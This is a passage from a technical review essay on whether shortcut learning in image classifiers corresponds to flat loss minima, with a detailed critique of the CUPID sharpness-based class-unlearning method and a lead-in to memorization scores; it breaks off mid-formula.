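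*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) reports a small experiment that comes closer to comparing a shortcut with the intended feature. The networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and in one version of the training data every even digit had a small white patch in a corner. The paper plots the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. Around the final weights, the loss was "surprisingly flat" for the network trained with the patch and valley-shaped for the network trained without it. However, the plot shows only one line through a high-dimensional space, and the two networks had different training data, one set of which was much easier to fit.

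The objection about rescaling weights is more serious for these comparisons than for a ranking of examples, because separately trained networks can differ in the scale of their weights as well as in the features they use. Still, the results from images and text roughly agree. I think it's reasonable to believe that networks relying on very easy features often lie in flat regions of the loss, provided those features fit all the training data.

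### From a flat network to flat examples

Scimeca and colleagues measured the colour network and the orientation network on the same pictures, so each picture was in a flat region of one network's loss landscape and a sharper region of the other's. All the features agree on these pictures, which makes them bias-aligned whichever feature is called the shortcut. The experiment therefore shows a difference between networks. It cannot show whether bias-conflicting examples lie in sharper regions, because it included none.

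One might hope to get from the network to its examples by arithmetic. The average loss is a plain average over examples, so the trace of its Hessian is also the average of the traces for the single examples. Suppose this average is 10 in a training set that is 95% bias-aligned, as Waterbirds is. These are three of the ways in which it could come about:

| Average trace, bias-aligned (95%) | Average trace, bias-conflicting (5%) | Average trace, all examples |
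|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 181 | 10 |
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The network is equally flat in all three cases. Sorting examples by curvature would fail in the first case, work well in the second and reverse the groups in the third.

A weaker conclusion does follow. If no example has a negative trace, the bias-aligned group's average trace can't exceed 10/0.95, or about 10.5, so in a flat network this majority must be fairly flat on average. But a bound on one group doesn't establish the contrast between the two groups that the argument is meant to support, and single examples within the majority can still be very sharp. The bound doesn't apply to CUPID's measure, because gradients can cancel in the average.

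A better argument for step 3 doesn't rely on generalization. Networks learn easy shortcuts early, which brings the loss on bias-aligned examples close to zero, and examples with very low loss usually have low one-step sharpness too. This probably explains much of the flatness found in practice. But because this argument derives flatness from low loss, it gives no reason to expect sharpness to provide information beyond the loss itself.

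Testing step 3 directly requires measuring the sharpness around both kinds of example in the same network. Kwon and colleagues do this and show the results in a histogram.

### Are hard examples sharp?

For step 4, Kwon and colleagues cite ImbSAM (2023), a variant of SAM for training sets in which some classes are rare. But a rare class differs from a bias-conflicting group. Waterbirds are the rarer class in the Waterbirds training set, at 23%. If examples of the rarer class are sharper, this should hold for all the waterbirds, including the 1,057 on water, which are bias-aligned. The 184 landbirds on water are bias-conflicting but belong to the common class. A sharpness partition that mostly picked out the rarer class would therefore put many examples on the wrong side.

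The step from "hard to fit" to "sharp" also depends on which kind of sharpness one means. Take a network that classifies by background alone, with a margin of $+m$ on every bias-aligned picture and $-m$ on every bias-conflicting one. Suppose also that a small step in the weights can move every margin by the same amount. In a model that is linear in its weights, the ratio between a bias-conflicting and a bias-aligned picture is then:

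| Margin $m$ | Ratio of losses | Ratio of gradient lengths | Ratio of curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 746 | 148 | 1 |
| 10 | about 220,000 | about 22,000 | 1 |

The gradient ratio is $e^m$, so one-step sharpness separates the two groups clearly, and more so as the network gets more confident. Curvature is the same for a confident mistake as for an equally confident correct answer, so it doesn't separate them. Step 4 is therefore plausible for the quantity CUPID computes, as long as the network still misclassifies the bias-conflicting examples, but it may be false for curvature.

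The column of losses matches a result that Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) prove in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. If a network follows the shortcut and its outputs grow by a factor $k$, the ratio of the bias-conflicting loss to the bias-aligned loss grows like $k e^{\alpha k}$ for some positive $\alpha$, so confident mistakes come to dominate training. The result supports step 4 only indirectly, because it is about loss and not sharpness.

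Barsbey and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that complicates this argument, from research on "opposing signals" (Rosenfeld and Risteski have studied outliers of this kind). During training, the loss landscape gets progressively sharper in the directions that correspond to such spurious features, and the network eventually gives those features less weight. Something like this might well happen in Waterbirds. A change in the weights that strengthens the link between water and "waterbird" lowers the loss on 1,057 pictures and raises it on 184, and a large enough change could raise it sharply on the second group. The shortcut would then create some of the sharpest directions in the landscape, even if most of the pictures it helps with lie in flat regions.

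### Training methods that look for flat minima

In most published results, training methods that favor flat minima make networks rely less on shortcuts. If shortcut solutions are flat, these methods should have the opposite effect.

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, trained networks both the ordinary way and with SAM on four datasets in which two features predict the label. Two of the datasets are photographs, and the other two combine images from standard collections, such as a digit and an item of clothing. They then fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to each network's last-layer representation, using balanced data in which the two features are unrelated. The lower the probe's error, the better a feature can be read from the representation. They call the feature with the higher error under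 ordinary training the hard one.

| Data | Easy feature | Ordinary | SAM | Hard feature | Ordinary | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | 10.9% | 8.7% | gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | bird | 11.7% | 7.8% | background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | digit | 0.1% | 0.1% | object | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | digit | 5.8% | 0.3% | clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM improved both features almost everywhere, which would be surprising if it pushed networks towards shortcuts. However, the hard feature is sometimes the shortcut. On Waterbirds the background, which is usually the shortcut, is the hard feature, perhaps because the networks had already learned to recognize birds from ImageNet. On CelebA the hard feature is gender, which is the shortcut when the task is to recognize blond hair. A probe also shows what information a representation contains, not which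 feature the network's own final layer uses. So the table is stronger evidence that SAM balances features than that it reduces reliance on shortcuts.

Springer and colleagues explain the balancing by looking at single training steps. SAM first shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss, then computes its gradient there. In their experiments, this shift weakened the easy feature's contribution relative to the hard one's. The shift therefore changes how much each example affects the weight update, because that effect is proportional to the error factor $1 - p$.

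Suppose in one picture the easy feature contributes 4 to the margin and the hard feature −1. The margin is 3 and the error factor is about 0.05. In another picture both features contribute 1, so the margin is 2 and the factor 0.12. Ordinary training gives the second picture 2.5 times the weight of the first, and the first does little to improve the hard feature because the easy one already keeps its error factor small. Now suppose the uphill step halves the easy feature's contribution. The margins become 1 and 1.5 and the factors 0.27 and 0.18, so the first picture now has the larger weight.

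The uphill step also slows the network's learning of the easy feature relative to the hard one, for all examples in a batch. Springer and colleagues tested the two effects separately on artificial data, using a simplified SAM that perturbs only the last layer. Each effect improved the hard feature by a similar amount, and together they matched the full benefit of the simplified method. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the perturbed weights spread the pull more evenly over the examples, but the researchers could not check the effect on learning speeds there.

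Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, prove a related result for a two-layer convolutional network. The data contain a fast feature, which has a strong signal but is missing from some examples, and a slow feature, which has a weaker signal but appears in every example. Ordinary gradient descent and SAM both learn only the fast feature at first, but the gap between the two features is smaller with SAM at every step of early training. They also prove that strengthening the slow feature in the data by the right factor makes one ordinary gradient step point in the same direction as a SAM step. Both features are valid in their setting, so the theorem is about easy and hard features in general, not about shortcuts.

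Vani and colleagues have a different explanation, which doesn't involve flatness either. They think the uphill step makes the network briefly forget some of the shortcuts it has learned for a small group of examples, so the gradient it then computes is less biased. To cause this forgetting, their modified step pushes the network's predictions towards equal probabilities once it is confident. In transformers trained on CIFAR-10, they measured how much label-irrelevant information the step removed from the predictions. That amount correlated with final accuracy more strongly than flatness did, but only for some settings of a threshold in their measure. They tested on ImageNet and similar data, where nobody has labelled the shortcuts, so it remains a conjecture that the network forgets shortcuts in particular.

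These explanations are compatible with shortcut solutions being flat, because SAM can reduce reliance on shortcuts for reasons unrelated to the flatness of the solution it reaches. But they create a problem for the argument as a whole, because SAM's success is one of the main reasons to believe that flatness and generalization go together. If flatness explains that success, it is puzzling that SAM doesn't favour flat shortcut solutions. If reweighting or forgetting explains it, the success is no longer much of a reason to believe step 1.

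Shortcut solutions may be flat only when the shortcut fits every example. Scimeca and colleagues and Shinoda and colleagues measured the loss only on examples that the shortcut fits. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the bird in 240 training pictures, and a network that relies on the background has to fit those pictures in some other way, which may well make the solution sharper. A network that relies on the bird has no such exceptions to fit, so it could be flatter. That would explain SAM's preference, but step 2 would no longer give any reason to think that a biased network is flat on realistic data.

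Large learning rates raise the same difficulty. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger rates made networks more robust to shortcuts on artificial data, on coloured digits with 2.5% bias-conflicting examples, and with a transformer on CelebA. Large rates did as well as or better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including ASAM, the adaptive form of sharpness-aware training. Yet in earlier work they mention, large rates early in training kept networks out of narrow valleys, so one might have expected such rates to favour flat shortcut solutions too.

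Barsbey and colleagues' explanation is again a form of reweighting. With a large learning rate, the network's outputs grow quickly, so while it still relies on the shortcut, it makes very confident mistakes on bias-conflicting examples. These mistakes dominate the loss of a batch and cause large updates that disrupt the shortcut. With a small rate, this effect is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. Across datasets, accuracy on balanced test data correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from bias-conflicting examples during training. They acknowledge that they don't have a complete explanation that includes the loss landscape.

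Batch size seems to matter in a similar way. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) treat training as a game in which the examples are players. Each example can train either the part of the network that detects the causal feature or the part that detects the shortcut, and its payoff is higher when its gradient aligns with the network's overall update. In the long run, training on the full dataset at every step mainly improves the shortcut part, while training on small random batches mainly improves the causal part. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches also reduced the reliance on colour. Researchers have long associated small batches with flatter minima, so this is another case where the method thought to find them favours the causal feature.

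The theorem assumes that the network has two separate parts, one for each feature, and it uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. If real networks were divided like this, the direction of an example's gradient would show which feature the example was training. Per-example sharpness measures only how much the loss rises, not the gradient's direction, so two examples that train different parts of the network can have the same sharpness.

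## Sorting examples by sharpness in practice: the CUPID unlearning method

CUPID (Causal Unlearning via Pathway Identification and Disentanglement) is the one method that sorts training examples by their sharpness. Kwon and colleagues published it in March 2026 for machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a network without retraining it from scratch.

### Forgetting a class in a biased network

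A company may need to unlearn data because privacy law gives people a right to have it deleted, or because some of it turned out to be harmful. Retraining without the data is reliable but takes a lot of compute, so most methods adjust the weights of the existing network. CUPID is meant to make a network forget a whole class. The forget set contains every training example with one label, such as "waterbird", and the ideal result is a network that never predicts that label but is as accurate as before on the retained classes.

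The simplest method, NegGrad, moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. When Kwon and colleagues ran it on a biased network, the loss rose much higher on the bias-conflicting examples than on the bias-aligned ones, so the examples the network had learned most easily were the hardest to remove. But the loss on the bias-conflicting examples also fell sharply during unlearning, and accuracy on them went up, although they belong to the class the network was supposed to forget. Kwon and colleagues think the network forgets the background instead of the bird, and they call this failure shortcut unlearning.

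A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose the margin of a waterbird picture is $b + \sigma a$ on water and $b - \sigma a$ on land, where $b$ is the weight on the bird, $a$ the weight on the background and $\sigma$ the strength of the background signal (the bird's is 1). Let $A$ be the sum of the errors $1 - p$ over all waterbirds on water, and $C$ the same sum over all waterbirds on land. A small NegGrad step then changes the margin of a waterbird on land in proportion to

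$$(\sigma^2 - 1)\,A - (\sigma^2 + 1)\,C.$$

If this expression is positive, the network gets better at recognizing waterbirds on land. That requires a background signal stronger than the bird's and enough total error on the water pictures. Take $\sigma = 2$, with 995 waterbirds on water at an error of 0.02 each and 5 on land at 0.9. The expression is then $3 \times 19.9 - 5 \times 4.5 \approx 37$, so the network improves on the land pictures. With 950 on water and 50 on land it is $-168$, so the network gets worse on them. With 980 and 20 it is about $-31$ at first. But the step also lowers the margins of the water pictures, so $A$ grows while $C$ can't exceed 20, and the expression eventually becomes positive. The loss on bias-conflicting examples would then first rise and later fall, which could reconcile the two observations.

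Kwon and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the background from the network's representation. The probe was much less accurate after unlearning, so unlearning had removed some information about the background. However, they don't report a matching probe for the bird. Without one, this result doesn't show that the network loses the background *instead of* the bird, as they claim, because a run of NegGrad that damaged the whole representation would lower the accuracy of both probes.

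Lu and Ji (2026) show in *Association Restoration Test* that a probe may reveal little about what a network uses. They compared seven methods for weakening shortcuts. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 11.8% after ordinary training and 81.3% with a method that retrains only the final classifier. Yet a linear probe identified the background within each class about equally well in all these networks, with 85.0% accuracy after ordinary training and an average of 84.6% across the seven methods. Lu and Ji then amplified the background component of each picture's features and passed the result through the network's own final layer. This often brought back the shortcut errors in networks treated with four adapted unlearning methods, including one derived from NegGrad.

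The accuracies that Kwon and colleagues report at the end of unlearning don't fit their explanation well. After NegGrad on the Waterbirds training set, the network still recognized 34.96% of the forgotten class. They report 36.41% for one group and a gap of 29.17 points between the groups, which puts the other at 7.24%. The overall figure is possible only if the second group makes up about 5% of the class, so that group must be the bias-conflicting one. On BAR, a set of photographs of actions in typical places, the same calculation gives 58.9% for bias-aligned examples and 2.3% for bias-conflicting ones.

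A network that had stopped relying on the background but still used the bird would recognize both groups about equally often. These results look more like those of a network that still relies on the background. Kwon and colleagues treat a large gap between the groups as a clear sign of shortcut unlearning, but one would also expect a gap in this direction if the shortcut had survived. The improvement on bias-conflicting examples may have been temporary, or it may have started from an accuracy close to zero.

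Shortcut unlearning is still plausible as a general phenomenon, because other researchers produce something similar on purpose. In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) put a red patch on half of the bird pictures in CIFAR-10 and used unlearning methods to remove the influence of the patched pictures. They did the same for a pose bias in bird photographs and a gender bias in smile detection. They report that unlearning reduced the disparities between groups in all three cases. Their forget sets consisted of examples that carry the bias, and CUPID's forget sets also consist almost entirely of such examples.

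The difference between how easily a network learns an example and how easily it forgets it may have less to do with shortcuts. In *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, Pan, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied such differences in CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and film reviews, which weren't designed around shortcuts. So an example that is easy to learn and hard to forget isn't necessarily classified by a shortcut.

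### The partition, the mask and the update

CUPID is meant to make the network forget the bird as well as the background. It needs only the forget set, which is useful when the rest of the training data is no longer available.

CUPID computes the sharpness $\omega(x)$ of each example in the forget set, using the original network's weights and a step of $\eta = 0.001$. The sharpest 5% become the "causal-approximated" set and the remaining 95% the "bias-approximated" set, on the argument that shortcut examples lie in flat regions of the loss. All the examples in the forget set have the same label, so CUPID avoids a problem with Just Train Twice, which selected many pictures only because their class was rare. However, CUPID always selects 5%, regardless of how many examples are actually bias-conflicting.

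**The mask.** The next step is to find the weights that matter for the causal set. CUPID gives each weight $\theta_i$ the score

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_i^2\; \overline{H_{ii}},$$

where $\overline{H_{ii}}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the causal set. The half of the weights with the highest scores form the "causal pathway" and the others the "bias pathway". A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 50 scores 0.25, for example, and a weight of 0.5 with a second derivative of 1 scores 0.125.

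LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced this score in 1989 to decide which weights to delete from a network. It uses a Taylor expansion of the loss to estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight were set to zero. The estimate leaves out the gradient, which is reasonable for the average loss at the end of training but less so here. One-step sharpness is nearly a gradient norm, so CUPID selects the causal set for its large gradients.

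The mask also involves no comparison between the two sets of examples, so a weight that is important for both the causal set and the bias set goes into the causal pathway. The bias pathway consists of the remaining weights, and the score does not establish that the network uses them for the background.

**The update.** Let $g_f$ be the average gradient over the forget set and $g_{\text{causal}}$ the average gradient over the causal set. CUPID splits $g_f$ into a part along $g_{\text{causal}}$ and a part at right angles to it. If $v$ is $g_{\text{causal}}$ divided by its own length, the two parts are

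$$g_{\text{proj}} = (v \cdot g_f)\,v, \qquad g_{\text{bias}} = g_f - g_{\text{proj}}.$$

It then applies each part only to its own pathway:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[\,\omega\, g_{\text{proj}} \odot m_c + g_{\text{bias}} \odot (1 - m_c)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $m_c$ is 1 for weights in the causal pathway and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The plus sign means the weights move in the direction that increases the loss, as in NegGrad.

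Suppose a network has two weights, with $g_f = (3, 1)$ and $g_{\text{causal}} = (2, 2)$. The projection of $g_f$ onto $g_{\text{causal}}$ is $(2, 2)$, and the remainder is $(1, -1)$. If the first weight is in the causal pathway and the second is in the bias pathway, the update is proportional to $(2\omega, -1)$. CUPID therefore decreases the second weight, which NegGrad would increase.

The method can go wrong when $g_f \cdot g_{\text{causal}}$ is negative. To a first approximation, this product is the rate at which a NegGrad step on the whole forget set raises the loss on the causal set. But in shortcut unlearning, NegGrad *lowers* the loss on bias-conflicting examples. If the causal set contained only such examples, the product would be negative and $g_{\text{proj}}$ would point in the opposite direction to $g_{\text{causal}}$. The update to the causal pathway would then reduce the loss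 on the causal set, strengthening what CUPID is supposed to erase. The formulas do not prevent this. A causal set with many bias-aligned examples can avoid the problem, because its average gradient is more like that of the whole forget set.

The meaning of $\omega$ in the update is also unclear. Kwon and colleagues say only that the sample's sharpness weights the update, but sharpness is a property of one example and $g_{\text{proj}}$ is computed from averages over sets. One could multiply each example's gradient by its sharpness before averaging, which would give the sharpest examples more influence, or multiply the whole update by the average sharpness of the current batch. These two versions could behave quite differently.

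### Results on three datasets

Kwon and colleagues tested CUPID on Waterbirds, BAR and their own biased version of NICO++. NICO++ contains photographs labeled by object and context. In the biased version, each of six animals usually appears in one context, such as cows on grass or lizards on rock. They report a ratio of bias-aligned to bias-conflicting training examples of 99.5 to 0.5 for all three datasets, and describe the test sets as balanced.

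Kwon and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 10 epochs on each dataset and picked one class at random as the forget set. They then ran each unlearning method for one epoch with a learning rate of 0.00001. The table gives test results for CUPID, the best of the other approximate methods, and retraining without the class. Forget accuracy is the accuracy on the forgotten class, so lower is better. The last column gives the accuracy on the group within that class that the network forgot least. They call this "worst-group accuracy", although it is the highest group accuracy in the class.

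| Dataset | Method | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy | Least-forgotten group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Retraining | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | DELETE | 100% | 8.73% | 17.47% |
| | CUPID | 100% | 6.02% | 12.05% |
| BAR | Retraining | 93.84% | 0% | 0% |
| | NegGrad | 90.60% | 30.26% | 30.35% |
| | Boundary Shrink | 92.05% | 30.26% | 30.38% |
| | CUPID | 88.19% | 3.75% | 3.76% |
| Biased NICO++ | Retraining | 77.93% | 0% | 0% |
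| | DELETE | 76.66% | 22.95% | 23.04% |
| | CUPID | 73.63% | 8.34% | 13.35% |

DELETE trains the network to diverge from its earlier answers on the forget set, and Boundary Shrink relabels each forget-set example as the nearest wrong class. CUPID had the lowest forget accuracy on all three datasets. It also had the lowest on the training data, at 6.91%, 7.70% and 7.71%, compared with 18.20%, 24.97% and 22.33% for the best of the other methods.

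CUPID also had the lowest retained accuracy of the methods compared on BAR and Biased NICO++, at 5.7 and 4.3 points below retraining, respectively. Part of its advantage in forgetting may therefore come from changing the network more. More steps or a larger learning rate would make any of these methods change the network more, so a fair comparison would tune them all to the same retained accuracy. CUPID's advantage on BAR is large enough that this would probably not reverse the ranking there, but nobody has checked.

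Waterbirds is an odd test of unlearning because it has only two classes. A network that gives every picture the retained label has 100% accuracy on the retained class and 0% on the forgotten one, exactly the same as a retrained network. The Waterbirds results therefore measure how close each method comes to a network that ignores the picture.

The difference between the two best methods on Waterbirds is also small. The percentages are consistent with a forgotten class of 332 test pictures, 166 on each background. CUPID's network still recognized 20 of them and DELETE's 29, and in both cases all were in the same group. If we treat the counts as independent samples, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

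The published numbers for the other two datasets, BAR and Biased NICO++, don't match an evenly balanced test set. If both groups were the same size, forget accuracy would be halfway between the two group accuracies, as it is on Waterbirds. Instead, the forget accuracies of the seven approximate methods other than CUPID almost equal their accuracies on the least-forgotten group. They fit a mix of 99.5 to 0.5, so Kwon and colleagues may have weighted the groups by their shares of the training data. CUPID's result on BAR fits the same mix, but its result on Biased NICO++ implies a mix of about 60 to 40. With equal weights, CUPID would still be ahead, but by less, with a forget accuracy of about 2% on BAR and 7% on Biased NICO++, against about 18% and 14% for the best of the other methods.

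Low forget accuracy doesn't prove that a network has lost the features of a class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for ten classes after unlearning with Boundary Shrink. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% to 10%, yet a linear probe on the network's features recognized 36% to 78% of that class's examples. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes one way this can happen. The final layer adds a constant, called a bias term, to the score of each class, and an unlearning method can make the constant for the forgotten class very low. The network then almost never predicts that class, even if it still extracts the same features from the picture.

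Kwon and colleagues try to rule out something like this with heat maps of the image regions that influence the network's answer. After CUPID, these maps no longer concentrated on the bird or the background, much like the maps from a retrained network. But they show only a few selected pictures, and a probe for the forgotten class would test this more directly.

### How much sharpness contributes

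CUPID could work well even if sharpness sorted the examples badly, because the method has several other parts. Three of Kwon and colleagues' results are specifically about sharpness.

The first is a histogram of the sharpness of both kinds of example in the same network. Bias-aligned examples lie in a narrow range near zero, while bias-conflicting ones spread more widely, with a long tail towards high sharpness. The argument from flat minima predicts this difference, and the histogram measures it directly. But one-step sharpness has the network's error as a factor, so a histogram of the loss, which Kwon and colleagues don't show, might well look the same.

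Group sizes matter as well, because the sharpest examples can still be mostly of the more common kind even when the two groups' sharpness distributions look clearly different. Suppose a class has 995 bias-aligned and 5 bias-conflicting examples, and the sharpest tail contains all five bias-conflicting ones but only 4.5% of the bias-aligned ones. The tail then contains about 45 bias-aligned examples and 5 bias-conflicting ones.

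Kwon and colleagues also added the parts of CUPID one at a time, with these results on the Waterbirds training set:

| Parts in use | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy | Gap between groups | Least-forgotten group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (NegGrad) | 99.81% | 34.96% | 29.17 | 36.41% |
| Partition | 91.32% | 20.38% | 21.11 | 14.58% |
| Partition and mask | 99.45% | 14.56% | 15.20 | 12.78% |
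| Partition, mask and update | 99.94% | 6.91% | 7.27 | 7.27% |

The partition on its own lowers forget accuracy by almost 15 points, but it also lowers retained accuracy by 8.5 points. With only two classes, every misclassified retained picture gets the forgotten label, so the network now gives that label to more retained pictures as well as to fewer forgotten ones. This looks more like general damage than targeted forgetting. It is also unclear what Kwon and colleagues did in this condition, since splitting the forget set has no effect until a later step treats the two parts differently.

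The two middle rows can't be right as printed. The accuracy on a whole class is an average over its groups, so it can't be higher than the accuracy on the best-recognized group. But the table gives 20.38% for the class and 14.58% for that group in one row, and 14.56% and 12.78% in the next. The gap between the groups is also larger than the best-recognized group's accuracy, which is impossible too. The cause may be simple, such as a copying error, but these are the only results for the partition without the routed update.

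Kwon and colleagues also removed the factor $\omega$ from the update and kept everything else, including the partition. Forget accuracy on the Waterbirds test set rose from 6.02% to 17.77%, or from 20 pictures to 59. This is only moderately better than NegGrad (78 pictures) and worse than DELETE (29) or training on random labels (31). On this dataset, most of CUPID's advantage therefore comes from using sharpness to weight the update rather than to partition the examples.

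The benefit of the weight $\omega$ might have little to do with causal features, because sharpness could simply be acting as a variable step size. Kwon and colleagues use the AdamW optimizer, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying all the gradients by the same constant has almost no effect. If the routed update goes through AdamW in the usual way, $\omega$ can matter only because it differs between examples or between batches. Replacing $\omega$ with the loss would test whether this variation has to come from sharpness.

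In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed parts of the update. Forget accuracy on the Waterbirds test set was 18.67% with the ordinary gradient, 12.77% with only $g_{\text{proj}}$, 17.73% with only $g_{\text{bias}}$ and 6.02% with both, so the two parts seem to work much better together. But they assume the partition is right in all four versions, and none uses a causal set chosen another way.

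### How pure the causal set can be

One can calculate an upper limit on how well the partition separates the two kinds of example. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the forget set is bias-conflicting, the partition selects a share $s$ of the forget set, and the selection includes a fraction $r$ of all the bias-conflicting examples. The fraction $r$ is called recall. The share of the selected set that is bias-conflicting, called precision, is then

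$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{s}.$$

If 0.5% of examples are bias-conflicting and the partition selects 5% as causal, precision is at most $0.005 / 0.05 = 10\%$, even if the partition finds every bias-conflicting example. In a class of 1,000 examples, the causal set has 50 members, and at least 45 of them are bias-aligned, meaning the shortcut still points to the correct label. A random selection would have a precision of 0.5%, so perfect sorting could improve on chance by a factor of 20.

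| Bias-conflicting share | Share selected | Highest possible precision | Precision of a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The limit of 10% applies to BAR and Biased NICO++. For Waterbirds, the results on the training data don't fit the stated ratio of 99.5 to 0.5. The accuracies of all eight approximate methods, including CUPID, match a forgotten class of 1,390 pictures, of which 69 (the usual 5%) are bias-conflicting. The causal set would then have about 70 pictures, almost exactly the number of bias-conflicting ones, so the calculation sets no useful limit for Waterbirds.

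Kwon and colleagues plot the composition of the causal set at different thresholds. When they select a larger share of examples, a larger share of the set is bias-aligned, and they acknowledge that the set is not pure. They argue that CUPID doesn't have to recover the true groups because it only needs two sets that the network processes differently, and that the causal set contains enough hard, bias-conflicting examples for causal features to dominate its average gradient.

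This could be true even at a precision of 10%, because the average depends on the length of the gradients as well as their number. If 5 bias-conflicting examples each had a gradient more than nine times as long as those of the 45 bias-aligned ones, they would contribute more to the average. But CUPID selected those 45 because they are the sharpest bias-aligned examples, so their gradients are also unusually long. Kwon and colleagues don't report whether the bias-conflicting examples dominate, though this could be measured directly.

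They also found that selecting 5% worked better than selecting a smaller and purer set. They suggest that the easier examples stabilize $g_{\text{causal}}$, which would otherwise depend too much on a few outliers. This is plausible because in a class of 1,390 pictures, the sharpest 1% would be only 14 and the sharpest 5% about 70. An average over 14 examples is more than twice as noisy as one over 70.

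Another possible explanation is the sign of the projection. The purer the causal set, the more likely $g_f \cdot g_{\text{causal}}$ is to become negative, so that the update strengthens the causal pathway instead of erasing it. Adding bias-aligned examples would make the product positive again. Under either explanation, CUPID benefits from examples that the partition puts on the wrong side, so good forgetting is weak evidence that sharpness has identified the causal examples.

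### Missing comparisons

The most informative experiment would keep the rest of CUPID fixed and choose the causal set in other ways: the 5% of the forget set with the highest loss, the 5% with the largest gradient norm, and a random 5%. The gradient norm should select nearly the same examples as sharpness, but the loss might not. If the loss worked equally well, the extra work of computing sharpness would be unnecessary. Partitioning by sharpness would not be helping at all if a random selection did as well. Kwon and colleagues report none of these comparisons.

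In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) tested how well related scores sort training examples. They ranked the examples by loss, by gradient norm and by self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on an example would change if it were left out of training. They then selected as many examples from each ranking as there were bias-conflicting ones in the data, and measured precision, the share of selected examples that really were bias-conflicting. A perfect score would have a precision of 100% at that selection size, so a low precision can only mean poor sorting.

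Jung and colleagues ran this test three times on each of four kinds of data, including Waterbirds. Self-influence, which is also built from the gradient of a single example, mostly had a precision below 25%. They warn that a method that mistakes bias-aligned examples for bias-conflicting ones may amplify the shortcut. They didn't test one-step sharpness, but the test would be easy to run on it because all these datasets come with group labels.

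Kwon and colleagues report no error bars, whereas Ahn and colleagues gave standard deviations over three runs for PGD's results on coloured digits. Kwon and colleagues also tested only one forgotten class per dataset, with one kind of network. The difference on BAR is too large for random variation to plausibly explain. But the most direct evidence about sharpness, from comparing results with and without the partition or the weight, comes from a single class in Waterbirds, which the network can forget just by giving the same answer to every picture.

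## Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled examples are sharp too

A network can get a picture wrong for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. The bird may be unusual, the picture may show two objects, or an annotator may have chosen the wrong label. One-step sharpness has the network's error as a factor, so it should be high for all these pictures as long as the network gets them wrong. A sharpness partition would then put them in the "causal" set along with the bias-conflicting examples. Most of the evidence on how many end up there comes from research on memorization.

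### Memorization and how to measure it

To memorize an example is to fit it in a way that depends on its having been in the training set, not on a rule shared with other examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure this by leaving the example out:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained on } S] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i].$$

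$S$ is the training set, "correct" means the network gives the label recorded in the data, and the probabilities are over random influences such as the initial weights. A typical picture scores about 0, because the network gets it right whether or not it trained on that picture. A mislabelled picture scores close to 1, because hardly any network would guess the wrong label without training on that picture.

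Bias-conflicting examples fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network classified every training picture correctly but only 60% of new pictures in its worst group. A picture left out of training is new to the network, so the average memorization in that group should be about 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. A network that fits all of a biased training set therefore partly memorizes the exceptions to the shortcut, much as it memorizes wrong labels.

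Computing the scores directly would take millions of training runs, because each example would need its own set of networks. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. They then used the same networks to score every example, comparing those trained on it with those that were not. This still took 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

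The pictures with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled, but many were still useful. About 32% of the ImageNet pictures scored at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random pictures. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 ImageNet test pictures for which the network's answer was strongly affected by particular training pictures. For 1,298 of these, only one training picture had such an effect, and it usually looked very similar to the test picture.

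One theory is that a useful rare example can be statistically indistinguishable from a useless one, such as a mislabelled example, so a network has to memorize both kinds to benefit from the useful ones. If so, a score that only reflects how hard an example is to fit will have trouble separating them.

### Curvature in the pixels

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, propose a score that uses input curvature and needs only one network. They nudge every pixel of a picture $x$ up or down at random by $h = 0.001$ and measure how much the gradient with respect to the pixels changes. With $v_i$ as a random list of +1s and −1s, the score is

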